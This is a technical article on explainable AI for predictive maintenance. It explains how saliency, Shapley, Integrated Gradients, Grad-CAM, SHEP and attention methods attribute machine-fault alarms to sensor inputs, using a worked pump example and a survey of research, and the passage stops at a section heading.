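# Explainable AI for predictive maintenance: from detected faults to root causes and advice for technicians

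## What a technician needs to know after an alarm

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when data on its condition indicate a coming failure, rather than at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. Companies use it for pumps, motors, gearboxes, turbines, trains and other equipment whose downtime is expensive. Increasingly, they analyze the data with deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. These models raise an alarm when the measurements resemble those of a failing machine, but they do not give a reason for it. Explainable AI (XAI) methods supply that reason so that engineers and technicians can judge the alarm, find the physical cause and choose a repair.

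PNNL, a US national laboratory, contrasts predictive maintenance with two older approaches. Reactive maintenance runs a machine until it breaks. Preventive maintenance is done at set intervals of calendar time or running hours. PNNL estimates that it saves an average of 12% to 18% over reactive maintenance, but it includes work that the machine did not need. Predictive maintenance is based on the machine's measured condition. For example, a driver who changes the oil every 3,000 to 5,000 miles is doing preventive maintenance, while one who practises predictive maintenance by sending oil samples to a laboratory might safely wait until 10,000 miles. Under PNNL's definition, predictive maintenance also aims to detect degradation early enough to remove or control the "causal stressors" behind it, which replacing the worn part does not do.

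The usual data are vibration, temperature, process measurements such as pressure, flow and motor current, and the maintenance log. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, describe how engineers condense raw signals into health indicators. These include the root mean square of the vibration, which measures its overall strength, and kurtosis, which rises when the signal contains sharp impacts. The same measurement can be evidence of a component's condition in one diagnosis and only an operating condition in another, and confusing the two can lead to a wrong diagnosis. The ISO standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025) gives the example of a turbine's body temperature. It is evidence about the condition of the body, but only an operating condition for a bearing, because the heat affects the bearing but a bearing fault does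 not affect the body temperature.

### Four tasks on one pump

Suppose an electric motor drives a water pump. An electronic unit called a variable-frequency drive sets the motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electrical supply. The motor bearing nearest the pump has a pit in its outer ring, which stays still in the housing. Each time a ball rolls over the pit, it gives the housing a small knock.

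The first task is to detect that something is wrong by comparing the current vibration with a baseline from healthy running. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) splits this into two steps. Anomaly detection finds unusual behaviour, and fault detection decides whether that behaviour is unacceptable. For example, a pump running at a rarely used speed may behave unusually but still be healthy. The sensor may also be at fault, so ISO puts a check of the measuring system before everything else.

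The next task is to locate the damaged part. The knocks recur at a rate that depends on the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed, so a vibration analyst can often trace them to this bearing's outer ring. Finding the root cause means explaining why the ring has a pit. The remaining task is to predict the remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles until failure, so that the plant can order parts and schedule the work for a convenient day.

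The knocks and any rise in temperature are symptoms, measurable effects of a fault. The pit is the failure mode, the way in which the part is failing. The root cause is the condition that must be corrected to stop the failure from coming back, such as a misaligned shaft. These labels depend on what is under study, so the pit is a failure mode of the bearing but may be the cause of a breakdown in the pump set as a whole. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2012), a vocabulary standard, also distinguishes a fault, which is a state, from a failure, which is an event. The pitted bearing already has a fault, but the failure happens only when the machine can no longer do its job. Predictive maintenance takes place between the two.

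ISO's 2025 standard defines diagnosis as identifying the root cause of an anomaly. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 102 papers, also describes fault diagnosis as identifying the cause, but treats it as a classification problem, in which a model picks one label from a fixed set. If the labels are "healthy", "inner ring damaged" and "outer ring damaged", even a model that is always correct can identify only a location and perhaps a failure mode, not the root cause.

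### Why the cause decides the repair

A failed or damaged bearing "is rarely the root cause of a machine failure", according to training material from the bearing maker SKF. The pit in the example could have at least three causes. *Damage and Countermeasures*, a guide from the bearing maker NSK, lists misalignment, foreign matter and poor lubrication among the causes of flaking, in which pieces of the rolling surface break away. Electric current can also pit the surface by arcing through the oil film and melting small craters in the steel. SKF's *Bearing damage analysis* describes this damage as common in motors that run on a variable-frequency drive without proper shaft grounding.

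| Root cause | What the opened bearing may show | What protects the next bearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned shaft | Flaking, and a running track that crosses the outer ring from one edge towards the other | Correct the alignment and mounting; check the accuracy of shaft and housing |
| Dirty lubricant | Dents from hard particles, then flaking that starts at the surface | Clean the housing, improve the seal, filter the lubricant |
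| Stray electric current | Small craters close together, in time a grey washboard pattern | Ground the shaft; fit an insulated bearing or one with ceramic rolling elements |

A new bearing will quiet the machine and clear the alarm in all three cases, but if the technician changes nothing else, it will run under the same conditions as the old one. The cause also affects the bearing's remaining life. SKF notes that after a temporary overload, or another event that weakens the steel, fatigue can set in at 5% to 10% of the bearing's rated life, so an estimate that assumes ordinary wear could be off by a factor of ten or more.

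Some causes are much more common than others. In SKF's records of bearing inspections, abrasive wear accounts for 26% of the failure modes, fatigue that starts at the surface for 16%, moisture corrosion for 14%, and leakage of electric current for 7%. The most common underlying causes are lubrication and contamination. The records only cover bearings that somebody chose to have inspected, so the mix in any one plant may differ. Still, these patterns make advice systems harder to judge, because "check the lubricant" will often be right even when the recommendation isn't based on the sensor data.

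ISO's cycle for establishing the cause starts with validating the anomaly and collecting data, continues through analysis, forming and testing hypotheses, and diagnosis, and ends with a recommendation and a follow-up after the repair. The diagnostician must always include the hypothesis that no fault is present. A test result that contradicts a hypothesis eliminates it, while a hypothesis that survives counts only as "not rejected" unless the tests give enough confidence to accept it. A model that processes vibration data can help with the analysis and suggest hypotheses, but most of the tests that would distinguish between the three causes of the pit require other evidence: a lubricant sample, an alignment check and a measurement of shaft voltage.

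A technician may be able to use the maintenance log to narrow down the possible causes before starting work. NSK advises inferring the probable cause partly from when the damage appeared, for instance soon after mounting, after a change of lubricant or after work on the shaft. An early alarm also helps. SKF warns that if a bearing runs until it seizes, it may be impossible to identify the failure mode or the cause.

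### What the models compute

The three main types of deep fault-detection model differ in what they train on. A classifier trains on stretches of signal that people have labelled, such as "healthy" or "outer ring damaged". It returns a probability for each label, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the correct one. An anomaly detector needs no examples of faults. A common design, the autoencoder, trains on mostly healthy signals by compressing each stretch into a few numbers and rebuilding the signal from them. It rebuilds unfamiliar signals badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. An RUL predictor trains on histories that run to failure. If a bearing failed at hour 1,000, the correct prediction at hour 700 is 300 hours, and training reduces the prediction error. Such histories are scarce because plants usually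 repair machines before they fail. Hamilton and Ali attribute the heavy use of public data sets, such as NASA's simulated turbofan engines, to this scarcity.

The classifier returns probabilities, the anomaly detector returns a score, and the RUL predictor returns a length of time, but none of these outputs includes a reason. Each model computes its output through many layers with thousands or millions of weights, and an engineer cannot normally point to one weight that represents a pit or dirty grease. Training also rewards only a small error, so the model may learn any pattern that reduces the error. That pattern may be the knock of a ball on a pit, or the hum of a cooling fan that happened to be running whenever somebody recorded the damaged bearings. The hum would be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no physical link to the fault. The model's output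 would look the same whichever pattern it used.

### Explaining a model or building a readable one

Engineers can explain a finished model without changing it, or build a model whose workings people can read. Many explanations of finished models are attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates these scores by averaging an input's effect over the different orders in which inputs can be added. Readable models include short decision trees, logistic regression and networks whose parts correspond to physical quantities. Cummins and colleagues use "explainability" only for methods applied to a finished model and "interpretability" only for models that are readable by design, though they acknowledge that many researchers treat the words as synonyms. In their sample, readable models were more common in papers on fault diagnosis,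 and added explanations were more common in papers on RUL.

With a readable model, nobody has to wonder whether the explanation matches the model, but the model may be less accurate. Hamilton and Ali find that traditional systems built from expert rules tend to be less accurate than deep learning, raise many false alarms and need constant manual tuning, while deep models need large labelled data sets and transfer poorly to new environments. A readable model can also rely on poor evidence. For example, a decision tree that splits on the hum of the cooling fan is entirely clear but useless on a machine without that fan.

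### From the alarm to the right repair

Whichever route the engineers take, a technician can rely on the resulting advice only if five things are true together:

1. The explanation describes the model. A heatmap may highlight a frequency that hardly affected the output, in which case the technician receives a reason, but not the model's reason.
2. The model uses physical evidence of the fault. If it reacts to the cooling fan, an accurate explanation will at least expose the problem, provided somebody recognises the fan's frequency.
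3. The evidence points to the cause. Knocks from the outer ring are good evidence of a pit, but they do little to separate misalignment from dirty lubricant or stray current.
4. The advice fits the cause. "Replace the bearing" is incomplete advice for a motor with an ungrounded shaft.
5. The technician uses the advice well, which includes rejecting it when it is wrong.

If each of these five conditions held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about six cases out of ten. Evidence for one condition is weak evidence for the next, and high accuracy on test data does not establish any of them.

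A classifier can score well on a test even when it is unclear whether it relies on physical signs of wear. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to judge the wear of milling cutters from vibration. It scored 98% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. When they tested the approach on tools left out of training, the average score fell to 56%. They attribute the drop to the fixed wear limits, which tools reach at different stages of their lives. They also caution that one kind of input, the average accelerometer reading, may act as a proxy for cutting time. A model that relies on cutting time can do well as long as every tool wears on the same schedule.

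Research has covered the five conditions unevenly. SHAP was by far the most common method in the papers Cummins and colleagues surveyed. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*, Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026) also found that the most widely used methods were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks inputs by their influence on a model. They found little use of LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and attributed this partly to doubts about whether it scales. A method's popularity does not prove that its explanations are correct, and some papers mention a method without showing any explanation it produced. Cummins and colleagues excluded 34 papers at the screening stage for this reason.

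Explanations for the people who do the repairs have received much less attention. Chen and colleagues report that a 2025 systematic review by Cação, Santos and Antunes found significant gaps in explainability for end users. Chen and colleagues add that attribution scores and plots suit model developers and data scientists, but that a machine shop may not have the expertise to turn such a plot into a decision to replace a tool. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a review of 63 articles, identifies a similar gap, concluding that systems must not only perform well but also fit maintenance workflows and the way maintenance staff think.

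Pashami and colleagues argue that the value of a predictive maintenance system depends much more on how operators respond to its alerts than on how accurate the alerts are. They also report no consensus on which kinds of explanation are relevant to the work. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) calls reluctance to trust opaque models "not irrational", since technicians are trained in physical mechanisms. It recommends SHAP and heatmap methods to address this reluctance, but concedes that experiments have not yet established how accurate the explanations from the faster, lightweight versions are or how they affect operators' confidence.

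## Finding which inputs raised an alarm: saliency maps and Shapley values

Engineers usually draw attribution scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map, when the model's inputs are points in a recording or cells in a spectrogram (a grid of a signal's strength at each time and frequency). Different methods of computing these scores can rank the same inputs differently, even when each works correctly.

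A very small model of the pump motor is enough to show why. Let v be the vibration of the bearing and t its temperature, both scaled so that zero means a cold machine at rest. The alarm score is

f = v + t + vt

The last term makes the score climb faster when both readings are high. At the time of the alarm, v = 2 and t = 1, so f = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Vibration alone accounts for 2 points and temperature alone for 1. The other 2 points come from the combination, and the methods differ mainly in how they divide these points between vibration and temperature.

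### Gradients

The gradient measures how fast the score rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed:

∂f/∂v = 1 + t = 2

∂f/∂t = 1 + v = 3

This ranks temperature first, which is correct for small changes. A slight further rise in temperature would add more to the score than an equal rise in vibration. But the ranking explains poorly how the score reached 5, because vibration has moved twice as far from zero as temperature has. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value. This gives 4 for vibration and 3 for temperature, which add up to 7 even though the score is 5.

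Gradients take little computation. Training a neural network already requires them, and one backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back through the layers, yields the gradients for all inputs, however many there are. But the engineer needs access to the network itself, not just its output.

A bigger weakness is that the gradient shrinks towards zero when the score levels off, even for inputs that raised the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the score is not zero. Alarms are prone to this problem because a classifier's fault probability can hardly rise further once it is close to 1. It helps to explain the raw score that the network computes before converting it to a probability, but the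 outputs of layers inside the network can level off too.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline value and records how far the score falls:

occlusion score of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline)

With a baseline of zero, removing the vibration leaves f(0, 1) = 1, a fall of 4. Removing the temperature leaves f(2, 0) = 2, a fall of 3. The falls add up to 7 because each removal also sets the combined term to zero, so the method counts that term's 2 points twice.

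The opposite error occurs when inputs duplicate each other. If a model raises the alarm when either of two temperature sensors is high, and both are high, then removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they caused the alarm.

Occlusion needs only the model's output, so it also works on a supplier's software that returns just a score. It takes one run for the original input and one for each input removed. For a long recording, engineers blank out a stretch at a time, which requires fewer runs but shows less precisely which part of the recording mattered.

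### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients to avoid the levelling-off problem. The method moves all inputs together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the line is given by v = 2α, t = α. Along it, the gradient for vibration is 1 + α, which averages 1.5. Vibration changes by 2, so its score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient for temperature is 1 + 2α, which averages 2. Temperature changes by 1, so its score is 2 × 1 = 2.

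The scores add up to 5, the total change in f along the line. Each small step changes f by the sum, over all inputs, of gradient times movement. Integrated Gradients adds up each input's contributions over all the steps, so the scores always sum to the total change in f. This property is called completeness.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 steps, and the gradient taken at the end of each one, the pump example gives 3.05 and 2.05, a total of 5.1. With a single step it gives 4 and 3, the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. Engineers should therefore check the total every time and add steps if it is too far from the correct value.

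### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. For a model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. The inputs switch from the baseline to their actual values one at a time, and each input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it switches, taken over all possible orders.

The pump model has two orders. If vibration goes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and temperature then raises it from 2 to 5. If temperature goes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and vibration then raises it from 1 to 5. Vibration's average is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 and temperature's is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. For d inputs, the general formula is

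φᵢ = Σ over S of [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]

S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, s is the number of inputs in S, and F(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this division has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each game. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing attribution methods share an additive form, and proposed SHAP values as the measure they approximate. The division is unique only after someone has defined F(S) by choosing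 what values the "absent" inputs should take.

The main obstacle is computing time. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible group of inputs, which takes 2ᵈ runs for d inputs. For 20 inputs that is about a million runs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond that point. A recording with 2,000 points would need about 10⁶⁰² runs. Software therefore uses faster methods. KernelSHAP tries a sample of groups and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly, but works only for models built from trees.

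Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the pump model because its score is a sum of simple products, but they can disagree on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

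### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

The remaining two methods use the inner layers of a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, so that each unit divides what it has received among the units that feed it. The basic rule divides in proportion to each unit's contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

R is the relevance of a unit and zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j. In the pump model, the final addition receives 2 from v, 1 from t and 2 from their product, so the rule divides the score of 5 into those amounts. The rule covers only weighted sums, so the engineer needs another rule for the product. Splitting the product's 2 points equally gives 3 for vibration and 2 for temperature. Treating temperature as a gate that scales the vibration gives both points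 to vibration, for totals of 4 and 1. This choice matters in practice because some networks for sensor data, such as LSTMs, multiply signals by gates.

LRP takes about one backward pass, but it requires full access to the network and a suitable rule for every type of layer. The result can also depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks that return the same output for every input. One subtracts 1 from the first input in an early layer, and the other does so later. LRP gave them different attributions. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as independent of such details under its standard rules, but given this counterexample, two networks with identical alarms may have different LRP heatmaps.

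Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a signal or image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse record of where its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps up and sets negative results to zero. *LiteInception* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in light aircraft, uses this version for time series:

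αₖ = average over time of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Aₖ is feature map k, y is the score of the fault class, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two-number pump model has no such layer, so consider a network with two maps, each covering the four quarters of a recording. If the first is (0, 3, 0, 1) with a weight of 2 and the second is (1, 1, 0, 0) with a weight of −1, their weighted sum is (−1, 5, 0, 2). The heatmap is then (0, 5, 0, 2), which mainly highlights the second quarter.

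Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass and produces smoother maps than the plain gradient, but they are coarse. The network in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), for example, reduces 2,000 vibration readings to 13 positions before its last convolutional layer. At 12,000 readings per second, each position spans about 13 milliseconds. A ball passes a given point on the outer ring of the test bearing about every 9 milliseconds, so a Grad-CAM map made at that layer could not separate one knock from the next. If earlier layers have mixed the sensors' signals, the map also cannot show which sensor contributed.

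| Method | What it needs from the model | Cost of one explanation | Scores for v and t, baseline zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Gradients | 1 backward pass | 2 and 3 |
| Occlusion | Output only | 1 run, plus 1 per input or patch | 4 and 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 passes | 3 and 2 |
| Exact Shapley values | Output only | 2ᵈ runs for d inputs | 3 and 2 |
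| LRP | Every layer, and a rule for each type | About 1 backward pass | Depends on the rule for products |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer and its gradients | 1 backward pass | Does not apply |

### Compared with what?

The pump scores so far compare the alarm with a cold machine at rest. Suppose the engineer compares it with normal running instead, when v = 1 and t = 1. The score at that baseline is 3, so there are only 2 points to explain. The temperature is the same in both states and gets zero. Vibration gets both points with occlusion, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. The plain gradient is still 2 and 3, since it doesn't use a baseline.

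With the same model and measurements, temperature accounts for 2 of the 5 points that separate the alarm from a cold machine, but none of the 2 points that separate it from a normal day. A technician therefore needs to know which baseline an attribution uses. The model can also still use an input whose score is zero. If the bearing had been cold, the same rise in vibration would have added 1 point instead of 2.

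Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline and the same definition of an absent input. Disagreements are common. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP ranked the same variables highest for a disturbance in a reactor's cooling water, but different ones when the feed's composition varied.

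### Choosing a baseline for machine data

Zero is the usual default baseline for time series, according to *TIMING* (2025), but its meaning depends on the data. In a raw vibration signal, a run of zeros indicates a stopped machine or a dead sensor. For a temperature in degrees Celsius, zero is the freezing point of water. Many engineers standardize each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes zero the training mean.

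The training mean is a more natural reference for quantities that can never be zero. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with models of physical fields, recommends it for quantities such as density. But the mean may be a state that never occurs, a problem that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises for climate and weather models. If a pump spends equal time at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute, its mean speed is 2,000, at which it may never have run. If half of the training recordings come from damaged machines, the mean mixes healthy and damaged readings. Averages make more sense for spectra than for raw vibration recordings, which average to nearly zero because the peaks of one cancel the troughs of another.

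For most alarms, the same machine in a healthy state is the better baseline, because the attribution then concerns what has changed. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero; the equivalent here is to confirm that the model reports no fault on the healthy recording. One recording may contain peculiarities of the day, so it is safer to average the attributions over several. Expected Gradients, described in *FRInGe* (2026), does this by averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a data set. The choice of recordings still affects the attributions. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tested this by explaining one fixed sample from each of four data sets while changing the background recordings ten times. Of the methods compared, KernelSHAP's maps changed the most.

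The healthy recordings should also come from a similar load, speed and surrounding temperature. Otherwise, the explanation for a pump that is only working harder than usual will be full of the normal effects of a higher load. But if the pump is failing because operators have overloaded it, a baseline at the same overload removes the load from the explanation. Where overload is a possible cause, the engineer can compute two attributions, one against healthy running at the present load and one against healthy running at the load the plant chose the pump for.

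Testing may not show which baseline is better. *OperatorSHAP* compared a zero baseline with a mean baseline on two physical problems and found no meaningful difference in how faithful the explanations were to the model, even though different baselines can produce very different maps. The paper recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution.

### Correlated sensors

Occlusion and Shapley values both run the model on mixtures of actual and baseline inputs. When sensors are correlated, some of these mixtures are physically impossible. For example, if a motor's current always rises with its load, the motor cannot run at full load while drawing its idling current, but the calculation may combine those two values. The training data contained no such combinations, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, and that output is included in the average. Integrated Gradients does not mix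 inputs this way, but the points on its straight line between the baseline and the actual input may also be unrealistic.

There are two main ways to fill in the absent inputs. The marginal approach draws them from the background data regardless of the inputs that are present, so it can create impossible combinations. The conditional approach draws only values that fit the inputs that are present. This avoids most impossible combinations but can give credit to an input the model never uses. For example, suppose a bearing has two temperature sensors that always agree, and the alarm score is the first sensor's reading. Each sensor averages 0 in the background data and now reads 1, so there is 1 point to explain. Marginal Shapley values give 1 to the first sensor and 0 to the second. Conditional values give each sensor half, because either reading is enough to predict the score.

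*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal approach for explaining the model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. Marginal values are also much simpler to estimate, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Researchers still disagree about which approach is better in general. After an alarm, technicians usually need to know first which inputs the model used, which favours marginal values. Conditional values could lead them to suspect a sensor that has no effect on the alarm.

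Marginal values can still mislead if the model uses both sensors. Suppose vibration contributes 3 points to an alarm and temperature contributes 4, but the model averages two temperature sensors. Each temperature sensor then gets 2 points, and vibration ranks first. The simplest remedy is to treat sensors that measure nearly the same thing as a single input. *GroupSegment-SHAP* does this automatically by grouping related sensors and stretches of time, and its maps stayed similar when the background recordings changed. *GRAIL* (2026) keeps the mixtures realistic by using a generative model to fill each gap with values that fit the rest of the signal, but this second model could be wrong about a rare fault.

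### Faster estimates for vibration data

Vibration recordings often contain thousands of points, and a heatmap over raw time points mostly marks the moments of impact, which are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore convert the signal to frequencies before explaining it. For instance, *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the frequency at which a structure rings from the rate at which a fault strikes it. Two-dimensional versions of these conversions produce even more inputs, which slows SHAP further.

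SHEP, which Chen, Dong and colleagues developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reduces the computation needed for Shapley values in two ways. It groups neighbouring frequencies or cells into patches and scores each patch as one input. It also replaces the many groups in the Shapley formula with two extreme cases. "Remove" takes the patch out of the actual signal, as occlusion does. "Add" puts the patch into otherwise unchanged background signals. The SHEP score is the average of the two resulting changes in the model's output.

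For the pump model, removing vibration lowers the score by 4 points and adding it alone to the zero baseline raises the score by 2, for an average of 3. Temperature gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. These are exactly the Shapley values because, with only two inputs, there are no other groups to consider. With more inputs, SHEP is an approximation. For example, if a score is the product of three inputs that all equal 1, removing any one lowers the score by 1 and adding any one to the zero baseline leaves it unchanged. SHEP therefore gives each input 0.5, for a total of 1.5, while the Shapley value of each is one third.

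The "add" step also picks up evidence that occlusion misses. A classifier may score "outer ring damaged" higher partly because the frequency typical of inner-ring damage is absent, and occlusion cannot show this because it only removes what is in the signal. In a simulation with known fault components, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that removal alone mainly identified the component that was present, while SHEP and SHAP also attributed importance to the absence of the other fault's component.

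With the frequency spectrum divided into 335 inputs, SHEP took 11.6 seconds to produce one explanation and SHAP took 61.3 seconds. With 22 inputs, the times fell to 0.4 and 18.2 seconds. Plain masking was faster than either, taking 0.3 seconds with 335 inputs. However, using only 22 inputs lost detail, and the map no longer separated the contribution of the fault that was present from that of the fault that was absent.

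The researchers also compared SHEP with SHAP on public bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University and on recordings from their own gearbox. Most of the cosine similarities between the two methods' maps were above 0.8, where 1 means the maps have identical shapes. This supports using SHEP in place of SHAP, but the SHAP values were themselves estimates from only five random orders. Both classifiers scored 100% on test data from small laboratory sets (476 bearing samples and 304 gearbox samples), so the results provide little evidence of how the method would perform on a model that makes mistakes.

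### Explaining an anomaly detector

An autoencoder gives a reconstruction error for each input rather than a score for each fault class. These errors add up to the anomaly score, so a map of them is a simple attribution. However, the largest error may appear at a healthy sensor, because the autoencoder reconstructs each value from the whole signal and an abnormal reading from one sensor can distort the reconstruction of another.

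Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, studied circuit breakers, which interrupt the current in a power grid. A breaker may stand still for long periods and then have to open very quickly, and operators rarely have labelled examples of its faults. The team fixed three vibration sensors to the spring drive of one breaker and placed a microphone a metre away. They recorded 340 opening operations, 60 in healthy condition and 280 with faults they had introduced. They raised or lowered the spring tension by 10%, used thinner oil in the damper that slows the mechanism, or combined a weak spring with thin oil.

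The method has three steps:

1. An autoencoder trains on spectrograms of the healthy operations only. An operation counts as faulty if its average error is more than three standard deviations above the healthy mean.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the operations into groups, using the 80 numbers to which the autoencoder compresses each one.
3. A small classifier learns to predict the group from those 80 numbers. Integrated Gradients then explains the classifier's choice in terms of the original spectrogram, with the average healthy spectrogram as its baseline.

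The autoencoder detected 275 of the 280 faulty operations (98.21%). The researchers had used all 60 healthy operations to train it or to decide when to stop training, so this result gives little indication of how often it would raise false alarms on new healthy data. The better of two standard clustering algorithms recovered the five conditions well, with most errors between a weak spring alone and a weak spring with thin oil. The researchers had set that algorithm to find five groups after examining how the fit improved with each extra group. The other algorithm, which determines the number of groups itself, put nearly all of the weak-spring operations into one group.

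Hsu and colleagues made the attribution maps readable by reducing each to a grid of four frequency bands and five 100-millisecond intervals, keeping the highest score in each cell. The grids for the two weak-spring conditions looked alike, with high scores at high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the start. As a check, the team blanked out up to 30% of each spectrogram. The classifier's confidence changed much more when they removed the highest-scoring cells than when they removed random ones.

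The grids explain why an operation belongs to one group rather than another, not why the autoencoder raised an alarm. An expert still has to identify the fault, for example by recognizing that a burst at a certain time and frequency means a weak spring. Hsu and colleagues already knew which faults they had introduced when they interpreted the grids. They tested a single breaker in a laboratory with no current flowing. Even there, the healthy operations split into two clusters by recording day, possibly because of room temperature or gas pressure, although these clusters differed far less from each other than from the faulty operations. A baseline for a breaker in service should therefore cover several days and seasons.

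### Which method to use

TreeSHAP is the natural choice for a model built from decision trees on a table of readings, such as average temperature and vibration strength, because it is exact and fast. Integrated Gradients is a good default for a neural network whose gradients are available, with readings from a healthy machine as the baseline. Its attributions can be checked quickly, since they should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) recommends either Integrated Gradients or occlusion for networks that predict remaining useful life from data like NASA's simulated turbofan engines. The study did not run KernelSHAP on every combination of sensor and time step because of the computation required.

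Grad-CAM is a quick first way to see which part of a recording or spectrogram deserves closer study when the model is a convolutional network. LRP suits teams that know their network's structure and can justify the rule for each layer. If a supplier provides only the alarm score, engineers can use occlusion on whole sensors or groups of sensors, or KernelSHAP if there are few inputs. SHEP is a reasonable compromise for long vibration recordings if the patches are narrow enough to separate neighbouring fault frequencies. For an autoencoder, the map of reconstruction errors is a sensible place to start because it needs no extra computation.

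Running two methods with the same baseline is worthwhile before an expensive repair. *LiteInception* pairs gradient-based methods with occlusion, which does not use gradients and so provides an independent check. A mismatch can also show that inputs interact. In the pump model, the occlusion scores add up to 2 points more than the actual difference, and those 2 points are the part of the alarm that comes from vibration and temperature acting together.

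## Attention weights and surrogate models

The Transformer, a type of neural network designed for text and now common for sensor data, uses attention weights to set how much of each part of the input goes into its next calculation. The network already computes these weights, so plotting them takes almost no extra work. They look like an explanation, and papers on machine faults often present them as the reason for a prediction. Engineers can also leave the network as it is and fit a simple model, called a surrogate model, to reproduce its predictions.

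### How attention combines readings

Suppose a network receives the last 30 readings from a pump's sensors. It first converts each time step t into a list of numbers. Learned matrices then turn that list into a query q, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The match between one step's query and another step's key determines the weight, and the value is the content that the step passes on. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the standard formula:

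αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d)

output = Σₜ αₜ vₜ

Here d is the length of the key. The first formula, softmax, makes every weight positive and makes them all add up to 1.

Take three time steps whose scores (q·kₜ / √d) are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the values are 0, 5 and 1, the output is

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1

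The first reading has by far the largest weight and adds nothing. Nearly all of the output comes from the second.

The first reading still affects the result, because the weights must sum to 1. Without it, the other two weights would grow to 2/3 and 1/3, and the output would rise to 3.67. If the output feeds an alarm score, the reading with the most attention lowered that score. A heatmap of attention cannot show this, since the weights are never negative. Lopardo and colleagues give an example from a network that classifies text as positive or negative. Two of the other methods they tried marked the word "questionable" as evidence against a positive classification, which attention could not do. Attention also ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike every other method.

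### Several heads, several layers and mixed sensors

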